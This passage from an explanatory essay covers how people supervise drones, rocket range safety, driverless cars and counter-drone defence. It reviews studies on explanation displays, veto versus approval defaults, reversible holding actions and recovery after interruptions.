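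A label like this warns the operator without showing what might be wrong. Showing uncertainty helped in Stowers's experiment, perhaps because the yellow text gave a cause that participants could check.

Showing uncertainty worked less well on a display meant for quick glances. Selkowitz and colleagues had participants monitor a simulated robot accompanying an infantry squad. Participants understood the situation better and trusted the robot more when icons showed its goal, its main reason and the resources it expected to lose than when they showed the goal alone or just the goal and reason. These advantages disappeared when the researchers added see-through squares to mark uncertain losses. Participants had to interpret the squares while following a moving scene, and nothing explained why the losses were uncertain.

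### Four drones at once

Explanations can also be harder to follow when they come from several machines at once. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021) examines a display for emergency workers supervising drones that search for people. The display explained why a drone had changed its behaviour, such as flying lower and slower to see better after detecting mist. In an early trial with 26 students, 83% couldn't understand or verify all the events that happened at the same time.

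The researchers cut the explanations down to a short label beside the drone that named, for example, the event and the response to it. A larger box with details and camera pictures appeared only when the drone's confidence was low. They then showed five 90-second videos of the display to 78 online workers, who watched one each, and to seven people with drone experience, who watched all five.

In two of the videos, two drones reacted to events at about the same time. 64% of the online workers understood both events with short labels, compared with 48% with detailed explanations. This is weak evidence for short labels, because only about 16 people watched each video on average and the two videos weren't identical. The comments also support short labels, since the most common complaint was that things happened too fast.

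More than 80% of the workers checked the camera picture, or wanted to, when a single drone reported something. When two drones did, only about 20% looked at both pictures.

Checking didn't always help, because experts could miss a false report even when the evidence was on the screen. In one video, a drone mistook an object for a person, and five of the seven experts accepted that somebody was there. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made over-reliance worse, but nobody watched the videos without explanations, so the study can't show this.

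Giving details only when confidence is low also has a weakness, because the display will always leave them out when the machine is confidently wrong. In one of the videos, a drone reported mist that wasn't there, with high confidence, so the display showed only the short label.

### When two machines disagree

Sometimes the operator can check one machine against another. *Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Andersson and Othman, 2026), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, tested what people do when the two conflict. The 33 participants supervised a simulated ground vehicle while a drone flew about 10 seconds ahead of it. When the vehicle stopped at a narrow passage and asked for help, participants could let it continue or take over.

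In the trials the researchers analysed, the vehicle's own camera always showed a clear road. In half of them, the drone's earlier picture showed a truck or fallen logs in the way. Participants took over in 31.8% of these conflicting cases, compared with 7.6% when both showed a clear road.

Participants took 3.6 seconds on average to decide, and the conflict didn't make them significantly slower. But in most of the videos, the drone's earlier picture unintentionally reappeared four to seven seconds before the request for help. This let participants start deciding before timing began, so their true decision time is probably longer, and the study may have missed a delay caused by the conflict. Taking over was also easy because the scenario ended there and nobody had to drive.

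Several participants didn't know how old the drone's picture was, and two thought the drone was following the vehicle. If it had been, its picture would have been newer, and taking over would have made sense. Andersson and Othman recommend showing the time difference between the two views. A label such as "12 seconds old" is quick to read and could settle some conflicts immediately.

Participants rated the reliability of the drone's information at 3.2 out of 7, compared with 5.7 for the vehicle's. Even so, only three said they would rather not have the drone's view, and most valued it for planning ahead.

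### What fits in the time available

The advice for 5 and 30 seconds below is inference, because none of these experiments compared levels of transparency at those limits.

In 5 seconds, the operator can take in the proposed action as a line on a map, the time left to choose, and one mark showing whether the prediction is in doubt. Reading a 20-word reason would take all 5 seconds. The Chalmers participants chose in less than 5 seconds, but they had been following the vehicle and had usually already seen the drone's picture. An operator who has just turned to the screen will need longer.

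A person with 30 seconds to decide has time to read two to four options rated on the same scales, the main reason for the recommendation, and the most doubtful assumption, stated in a phrase such as "wind unknown". If two machines' outputs conflict, the display should show how old each machine's information is. The rest of the reasoning can be one click away.

When the operator has several minutes, the display can show how the software reached its scores, which conditions it took into account and what would change its recommendation. The plan A and plan B experiments support this, at least for a two-minute choice between two plans. As the deadline approaches, the display should return to the 5-second version, so an operator who is still reading can see that it is time to choose.

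## From choice to command

An operator who has chosen correctly still has to get the command to the machine. They may press the wrong control, press the right one too late, or be out of the room when the command is needed. Designers can guard against each of these failures, but guarding against one can make another more likely.

### Arm, then destruct

An officer has to press two covered buttons to destroy a rocket launched from Wallops. One sends an "arm" signal, which gets the termination system ready, and the other sends a "destruct" signal, which sets it off. Someone who leans on the panel or reaches for the wrong button is unlikely to press both.

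The extra step also delays destruction when the officer intends it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that officers have to destroy one rocket in 50, each second of delay raises the chance of hurting someone by 0.1 percentage points, and hurting someone is 50 times as bad as losing the rocket. A one-second step then does as much expected harm per launch as a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing a rocket (1/50 × 0.001 × 50), so it's worth having if it prevents more than one accidental destruction in every 1,000 launches.

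The delay matters less if the officer can arm the destruct system while still deciding. If the impact point starts to wander, they can arm it and keep watching, with only one more button to press to destroy the rocket. While it is armed, a single slip could destroy a healthy rocket, so they also need a quick way to disarm it. This works only if arming does nothing else, because an arm signal that also shut down the engines would end the mission.

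In their 2019 assessment of the range safety room at Wallops, Null and colleagues approved of covered push buttons for this job. The buttons give the officer immediate feedback. They advised against touchscreens for safety-critical commands because touchscreens register too many unintended touches, but considered them suitable for settings that are chosen before launch and then left alone. Cape Canaveral and Vandenberg also have buttons that staff can reprogram. This makes the buttons flexible, but officers are more likely to make mistakes after a change, so they need retraining each time.

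Wallops was about to replace its termination panel. The buttons on the old one followed no intuitive pattern, and officers needed a lot of training to use it. The new one was simpler, but it stood upright in a rack instead of lying in the desk, and nobody had yet checked whether that made the buttons awkward to press.

NASA had wanted the team to evaluate prototypes, but none were ready, so the team based its 31 findings on interviews, visits to other ranges, two launches it watched, and published design standards. The findings are expert judgments, and nobody measured how quickly or accurately officers used the controls.

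### The room around the buttons

Many of the problems Null and colleagues found had little to do with the termination panel. The range safety officer and the flight safety officer, who most needed to check each other's screens, sat at opposite ends of a straight console with two colleagues between them. Management had separated them so they would talk over the recorded voice network instead of leaning across to each other.

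The process didn't work very well at Wallops when an 80-foot patrol boat turned up in the danger area less than 15 minutes before a small research rocket was due to lift off. Staff left their seats and discussed the boat off the network. The surveillance officer had to work out the risk by hand while several people crowded round, looked at the screens and asked questions. Wallops has since added software that does this calculation.

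The assessment recommends arranging the displays so that the two officers can check each other's work. It doesn't recommend a console shape, because no data or standard shows whether curved or straight is better.

Other problems were smaller but could cost seconds:

- The surveillance officer had as many as four keyboards and mice, with no reliable way to tell which belonged to which computer.
- The range safety officer had to switch displays during the flight, using a keyboard that wasn't in front of them. If an officer has 2.5 seconds to decide, reaching for a keyboard could easily use up one of them.
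- Staff could listen to up to 24 voice channels at once, but nobody had trained them to do it. In rehearsals they used "copy", "roger" and "yeah" interchangeably.
- Wind data that the flight safety officer needed arrived by email three and a half minutes before a launch, so the officer had to watch an inbox during the final countdown.

The officers had also stuck printed notes around their screens. The display showed battery voltages, for example, but didn't warn them when a voltage became unhealthy, so they had to judge the numbers themselves. Null and colleagues wanted this information on the display, although paper still works when a screen fails. They also wanted an alert when a rocket broke a mission rule. Both changes would save time, but the alert would also be a recommendation to destroy the rocket, with the risks that recommendations bring.

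It wasn't always clear who should do what. During training, the range safety officer often did jobs that belonged to the flight safety officer, depending on who sat where. This may be harmless on a normal flight, but in an emergency each officer could expect the other to act.

Training helps with some of this. Cape Canaveral's officers practise every month and use scripted phrases, which they said reduced informal talk. But Vandenberg's officers reported that they still had communication problems when a flight went wrong, even though they considered their training programme robust.

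### When the operator says nothing

A system that proposes an action needs a rule for what to do if nobody answers. It can wait for approval, which is level 5 on the scale of automation, or act unless somebody vetoes the action in time, which is level 6. It can also take a holding action, such as circling, until the operator answers.

The best rule depends on which mistake is worse. Let q be the chance that the proposed action is right, W the cost of acting wrongly and M the cost of failing to act when the system should have. If silence means no, the average cost is qM. If silence means yes, it is (1 − q)W. Acting is therefore the better of these two defaults when

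q > W/(W + M)

The table adds a holding action that costs 2 whenever the system uses it. (The numbers are invented, except that the 9% comes from the earlier Patriot example, where one warning in eleven was correct.)

| Proposal | q | W | M | Silence means no | Silence means yes | Hold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Redirect a drone drifting towards a town | 80% | 1 | 20 | 16 | 0.2 | 2 |
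| Destroy a drone that has strayed over farmland | 50% | 50 | 40 | 20 | 25 | 2 |
| Fire at an aircraft that may be a missile | 9% | 500 | 500 | 45 | 455 | impossible |

The system should redirect the first drone without waiting, because a needless turn does almost no harm. It should make the second drone circle. It shouldn't fire at the aircraft without approval, even though a real missile would do as much harm as a mistaken shot. A single system may need all three rules, one for each kind of command.

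The value of q should be the chance that the action is right *given that nobody objected*. Silence is some evidence that the proposal is sound if the operator is watching and usually catches mistakes, but it's no evidence if they are busy with another drone.

### One person, four drones

Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, compared approval with veto in a simulation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). One person supervised four drones that had to attack 19 targets in half an hour, each within a short window. The software helped in one of four ways:

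| Level | What the software did |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Listed times and targets in a table |
| 2 | Showed the same information as a coloured timeline |
| 4 | Also marked busy periods and suggested postponing particular targets |
| 6 | Showed the timeline, and armed and fired by itself unless the person vetoed it |

At the first three levels, a drone that reached its target circled until the person told it to arm and fire, so a person who gave no order both refused the strike and kept the drone waiting. At level 6, a box with a countdown appeared up to 30 seconds before each action, and the action went ahead unless the person objected.

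Nine of the twelve participants were officer trainees or serving Air Force officers, and all twelve had at least 90 minutes of training. Everyone did one session with seven unexpected changes, such as a new target or a drone that had to return to base, and another with 13. Only three people worked at each level, so one unusually good or bad participant could shift a result considerably.

With seven changes, the levels made no significant difference to the overall score. With 13, people at level 6 did significantly better than those at level 4 (p = 0.032). Levels 1 and 2 didn't differ significantly from level 6.

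The poor result at level 4 surprised the researchers, who had expected suggestions to help. Participants could ask headquarters to postpone a target, and the chance of approval was 1 − exp(−t/450), where t was the number of seconds left before the deadline. The chance was 86% with 15 minutes left, 49% with five minutes and 6% with 30 seconds. Participants didn't know the formula, but they knew that early requests were more likely to be approved. At level 4 they kept asking until the last moment, even though each request took five seconds and postponing one target could make the drone late for the next. They were trying to perfect the whole schedule while drones that needed an immediate command kept circling.

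### Late because nobody noticed

Mitchell and colleagues also measured how long drones spent waiting or doing something useless because of the person in charge. On average, at least one drone was in this state for 346 seconds of a 30-minute session. The researchers sorted the delays by cause:

| Cause of the delay | Seven changes | 13 changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The person hadn't noticed that a drone needed them | 63% | 72% |
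| The person was busy with another drone | 5% | 11% |
| The person was working out or entering the command | 32% | 17% |

The last row, calculated from the other two, shows the only delays that better buttons could shorten. Most of the time was lost before people started the command, and those who lost more time at that stage also had much lower scores (a correlation of −0.89).

A holding action can make this worse, because a drone circling safely doesn't attract attention. One participant left a drone over a target for more than seven minutes, and it missed all three of its remaining targets. The other drones did fairly well, since the participant had in effect given up on one to look after the rest. Another overloaded participant tried to keep all four going and made mistakes with every one. A hold therefore needs its own alarm that becomes harder to ignore as the fuel runs down.

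Acting by default had a different risk. Orders sometimes cancelled a target at short notice, and participants then had to stop the attack. They wrongly destroyed one target across the sessions with seven changes, and seven targets across the sessions with 13 changes. Each person had about three chances to make this mistake in the busier session, so it happened roughly one time in five.

Eight mistakes among twelve people are too few to show which rule is safer, and the difference between levels was far from significant (p = 0.878). In their summary, the researchers report more of these mistakes at level 6, the veto rule, but in their conclusion they name level 1 as the worst. The mistakes do show that requiring a person to press the button didn't prevent wrong attacks.

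People at level 6 cancelled an attack 13 times but used the veto box for only five of these. The other eight times, they removed the target from the drone's plan, which took more steps. The researchers took this as a sign that people understood the situation and weren't just clicking on boxes. People may also have felt safer removing a target early than waiting for a countdown. Either way, a veto button shouldn't be the only way to stop an action.

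The MIT laboratory then tried to fix level 4. *Decision Support Design for Workload Mitigation in Human Supervisory Control* (Brzezinski and Cummings, 2006) describes a bar that showed whether a request to postpone a target had a low, medium or high chance of approval, and a small star-shaped chart for each drone that grew points when its schedule had problems. One version showed how each possible change would affect that drone's own schedule. Another showed the combined effect of several changes on all four drones.

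People with the first version performed better and understood the situation better than people with the second version or no chart. The second version contained the fuller forecast but was no better than having no chart. Brzezinski and Cummings think it gave people more information than they could take in. It also didn't let them directly compare the alternatives for a single decision, which someone about to give a command needs to do.

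### From reversible to irreversible

An operator who isn't sure what is wrong can start with the options that are easiest to take back. For a drone or a vehicle, the usual order is roughly this:

| Option | What it costs | Can the operator take it back? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wait | Time | Yes, until the machine reaches the boundary |
| Hold | Time and fuel | Yes, while the fuel lasts |
| Redirect | Delay, and perhaps the mission | Usually, if there is enough fuel to turn back |
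| Land or stop | Usually the mission | Sometimes; a car can drive on, but a drone in a field may need a crew to fetch it |
| Disable | Control over where the machine comes down | Rarely, once it is falling |
| Destroy | The machine, and any harm from debris | No |

The sensible rule is to use the mildest option that could work, provided it leaves time for a stronger one if it fails. Waiting is at the top of the table, but it is the wrong choice if it uses up the time needed for the options below it.

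In the earlier drone example, a redirect took 15 seconds to show a result, so the operator had to start it by second 30 to keep destruction as a fallback. If an order to circle shows a result in 5 seconds, the operator can give it as late as second 40. That leaves 30 seconds to think instead of 20, and if the drone starts circling, the operator can keep thinking until its fuel runs out.

If the drone doesn't start circling, the operator should skip the next step in the table, a redirect, and go straight to an option that can work without the radio link or the steering. A redirect probably depends on the same link and steering as the circling command, and there is no time left to try it. The table's order is a starting point, but how the options depend on each other matters just as much.

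The same order can guide the design of the controls. A command to circle should take one press, since an accidental press is easy to correct. A command to destroy should have a covered control and require a second step. If an "Are you sure?" prompt follows every command, the operator loses time on the harmless ones and may learn to answer yes without reading.

### Somebody else's drone

A defender can't order an intruding drone to circle or turn round, but can try to keep whatever it threatens out of its way. An airport can stop take-offs, and concert organisers can move the crowd under cover. These measures are disruptive but reversible, and they reduce the harm the drone could do while people find out whose it is.

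Jamming the drone's radio link looks like the next mildest step, but the defender doesn't control what the drone does afterwards. It may land, hover, fly home or carry on, depending on its stored instructions. A drone that steers itself without a link may not react at all. Jamming can also interfere with other people's radios, and jamming satellite navigation near an airport could affect airliners. Catching the drone in a net keeps more of it intact, but somebody has to get close enough.

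Shooting down a drone brings back the problem of falling debris, which includes shots that miss. A drone that loses all power at a height of 300 metres takes about 8 seconds to fall. If it was flying at 30 metres per second, it could travel another 235 metres as it fell, ignoring air resistance. The defender therefore has to hit it at least that far from the crowd, which leaves 8 fewer seconds to decide.

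The earlier threshold for destroying a machine changes too, because the defender isn't losing their own drone. If the value of the intruder hardly counts, the defender should shoot when

p > D/H

where p is again the chance of harm, H its size and D the average harm from debris. Over open water D is close to zero and even a small suspicion may be enough. Over a crowd, D may be a tenth of H, and the defender should be more than 10% sure. If the drone carries nothing dangerous, the fall could be the worst thing that happens.

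The law may also determine who can act. In the United States, damaging a drone in flight is generally a federal crime, as with other aircraft. Congress exempted the departments of Defense, Energy, Justice and Homeland Security under certain conditions, and in December 2025 it extended a similar exemption to state and local police with federal training. A guard who sees a drone may therefore have to call somebody else, which adds to the time it takes to carry out the decision. Sites that expect drones can save that time by deciding beforehand who may order each action.

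### Cars that stop and ask

For a driverless car, the holding action is usually to stop. Suppose a car is travelling at 13 metres per second (about 30 miles per hour) when its software detects something 80 metres ahead that it can't interpret. The car would reach the object in about 6 seconds, but it needs 28 metres to brake gently to a stop, so a remote helper has 4 seconds to answer before braking has to start. Once the car has stopped, the helper may have minutes to answer.

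Stopping also makes the signal delay less important. The moving car travels more than 3 metres in a quarter of a second, so the helper's picture is always slightly out of date. Once the car has stopped, it is where the picture shows it, although the traffic around it may have moved.

The extra time is useful only if a helper is free. Suppose 100 cars each ask for help once an hour on average, and each request takes about 30 seconds to answer. A single helper would have 50 minutes of work an hour, but because the requests come at random, the average car would wait two and a half minutes before the helper looked at it, under the standard queueing formula. A second helper would cut the average wait to about 6 seconds.

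The formula assumes that each car needs help independently of the others, but a single event can make them all need it at once. Two helpers would then take 25 minutes to help all 100 cars.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights in a large part of San Francisco. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, said afterwards that its cars normally treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm. The power cut caused a spike in these requests, some answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. A holding action, such as stopping to wait for an answer, can be harmless for one car but block a street when dozens of cars take it together.

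Even a single car can stop in a bad place. If it stops on a railway crossing, it has to move before the next train arrives, and if it stops in front of a fire station, it can delay the response to an unrelated emergency. The software therefore needs to choose where to stop as well as when, and the helper needs to see how much harm the wait is causing.

Moving to a better place can be dangerous as well. In October 2023, also in San Francisco, another car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is a reasonable default after most minor collisions because it clears the road. Here, the car should have stayed where it was until a person had checked what it had hit, because standing still is easier to reverse than driving to the kerb when the software can't tell.

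### Coming back after an interruption

Operators also answer phones, report to superiors and deal with other machines. In *Mitigating Supervisory-level Interruptions in Mission Control Operations*, Scott, Wan and colleagues (2008) tested a display meant to help operators resume a decision after an interruption. Twelve people aged 18 to 23, half of them officer trainees, each commanded a simulated team of drones protecting a convoy. Three times in a session, they had to go to the next room and spend a minute on a puzzle.

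Some participants had a timeline of important events on a tablet. It marked attacks on the convoy, lost drones, strikes that would come too late, and changes in the communication links. Tapping most events showed more detail on the large map for five seconds.

The timeline did not significantly affect how quickly people took their first useful action after returning from an interruption (p = 0.31) or the quality of their decisions (p = 0.24). Among the trainees, those who had the timeline took about 25 seconds longer to recover than those who didn't, while among the other participants the difference was about one second. The timeline may have improved decisions in complicated situations, especially among people without military training, but the groups were too small to confirm this. Technical problems forced the researchers to leave out the third interruption.

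Only two participants touched the timeline. Most compared the map with their memory of how it had looked before they left, and some also noted the time so that they could look for newer messages. Participants found it distracting to look back and forth between the tablet and the large screens. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how useful such a history is to people who look at it, but it suggests that a recovery tool belongs on the main display, where an operator in a hurry is already looking.

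Scott and colleagues had more success with an earlier tool, which let people replay the map as it was at the time of an event. It was especially helpful when people had missed complicated changes. Scott and colleagues also cite research by Altmann and Trafton in which people resumed a task faster if they had a moment to prepare before the interruption, or if something on the screen, such as a cursor, marked where they had stopped. For an operator, that mark could be a line such as "Drone 3: redirect or hold, 2:10 left".

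Recovery time also affects how long a veto period should be. In this experiment, people without military training took about 13 seconds on average to act after an interruption, and the trainees took about 20. Someone who returns just as a 30-second countdown begins would have 10 to 17 seconds to spare, but someone who leaves for a minute could miss all of it, and the system would treat their absence as consent. If the system can hold safely, it could prompt the operator to acknowledge the proposal before the countdown starts, and hold if nobody does.
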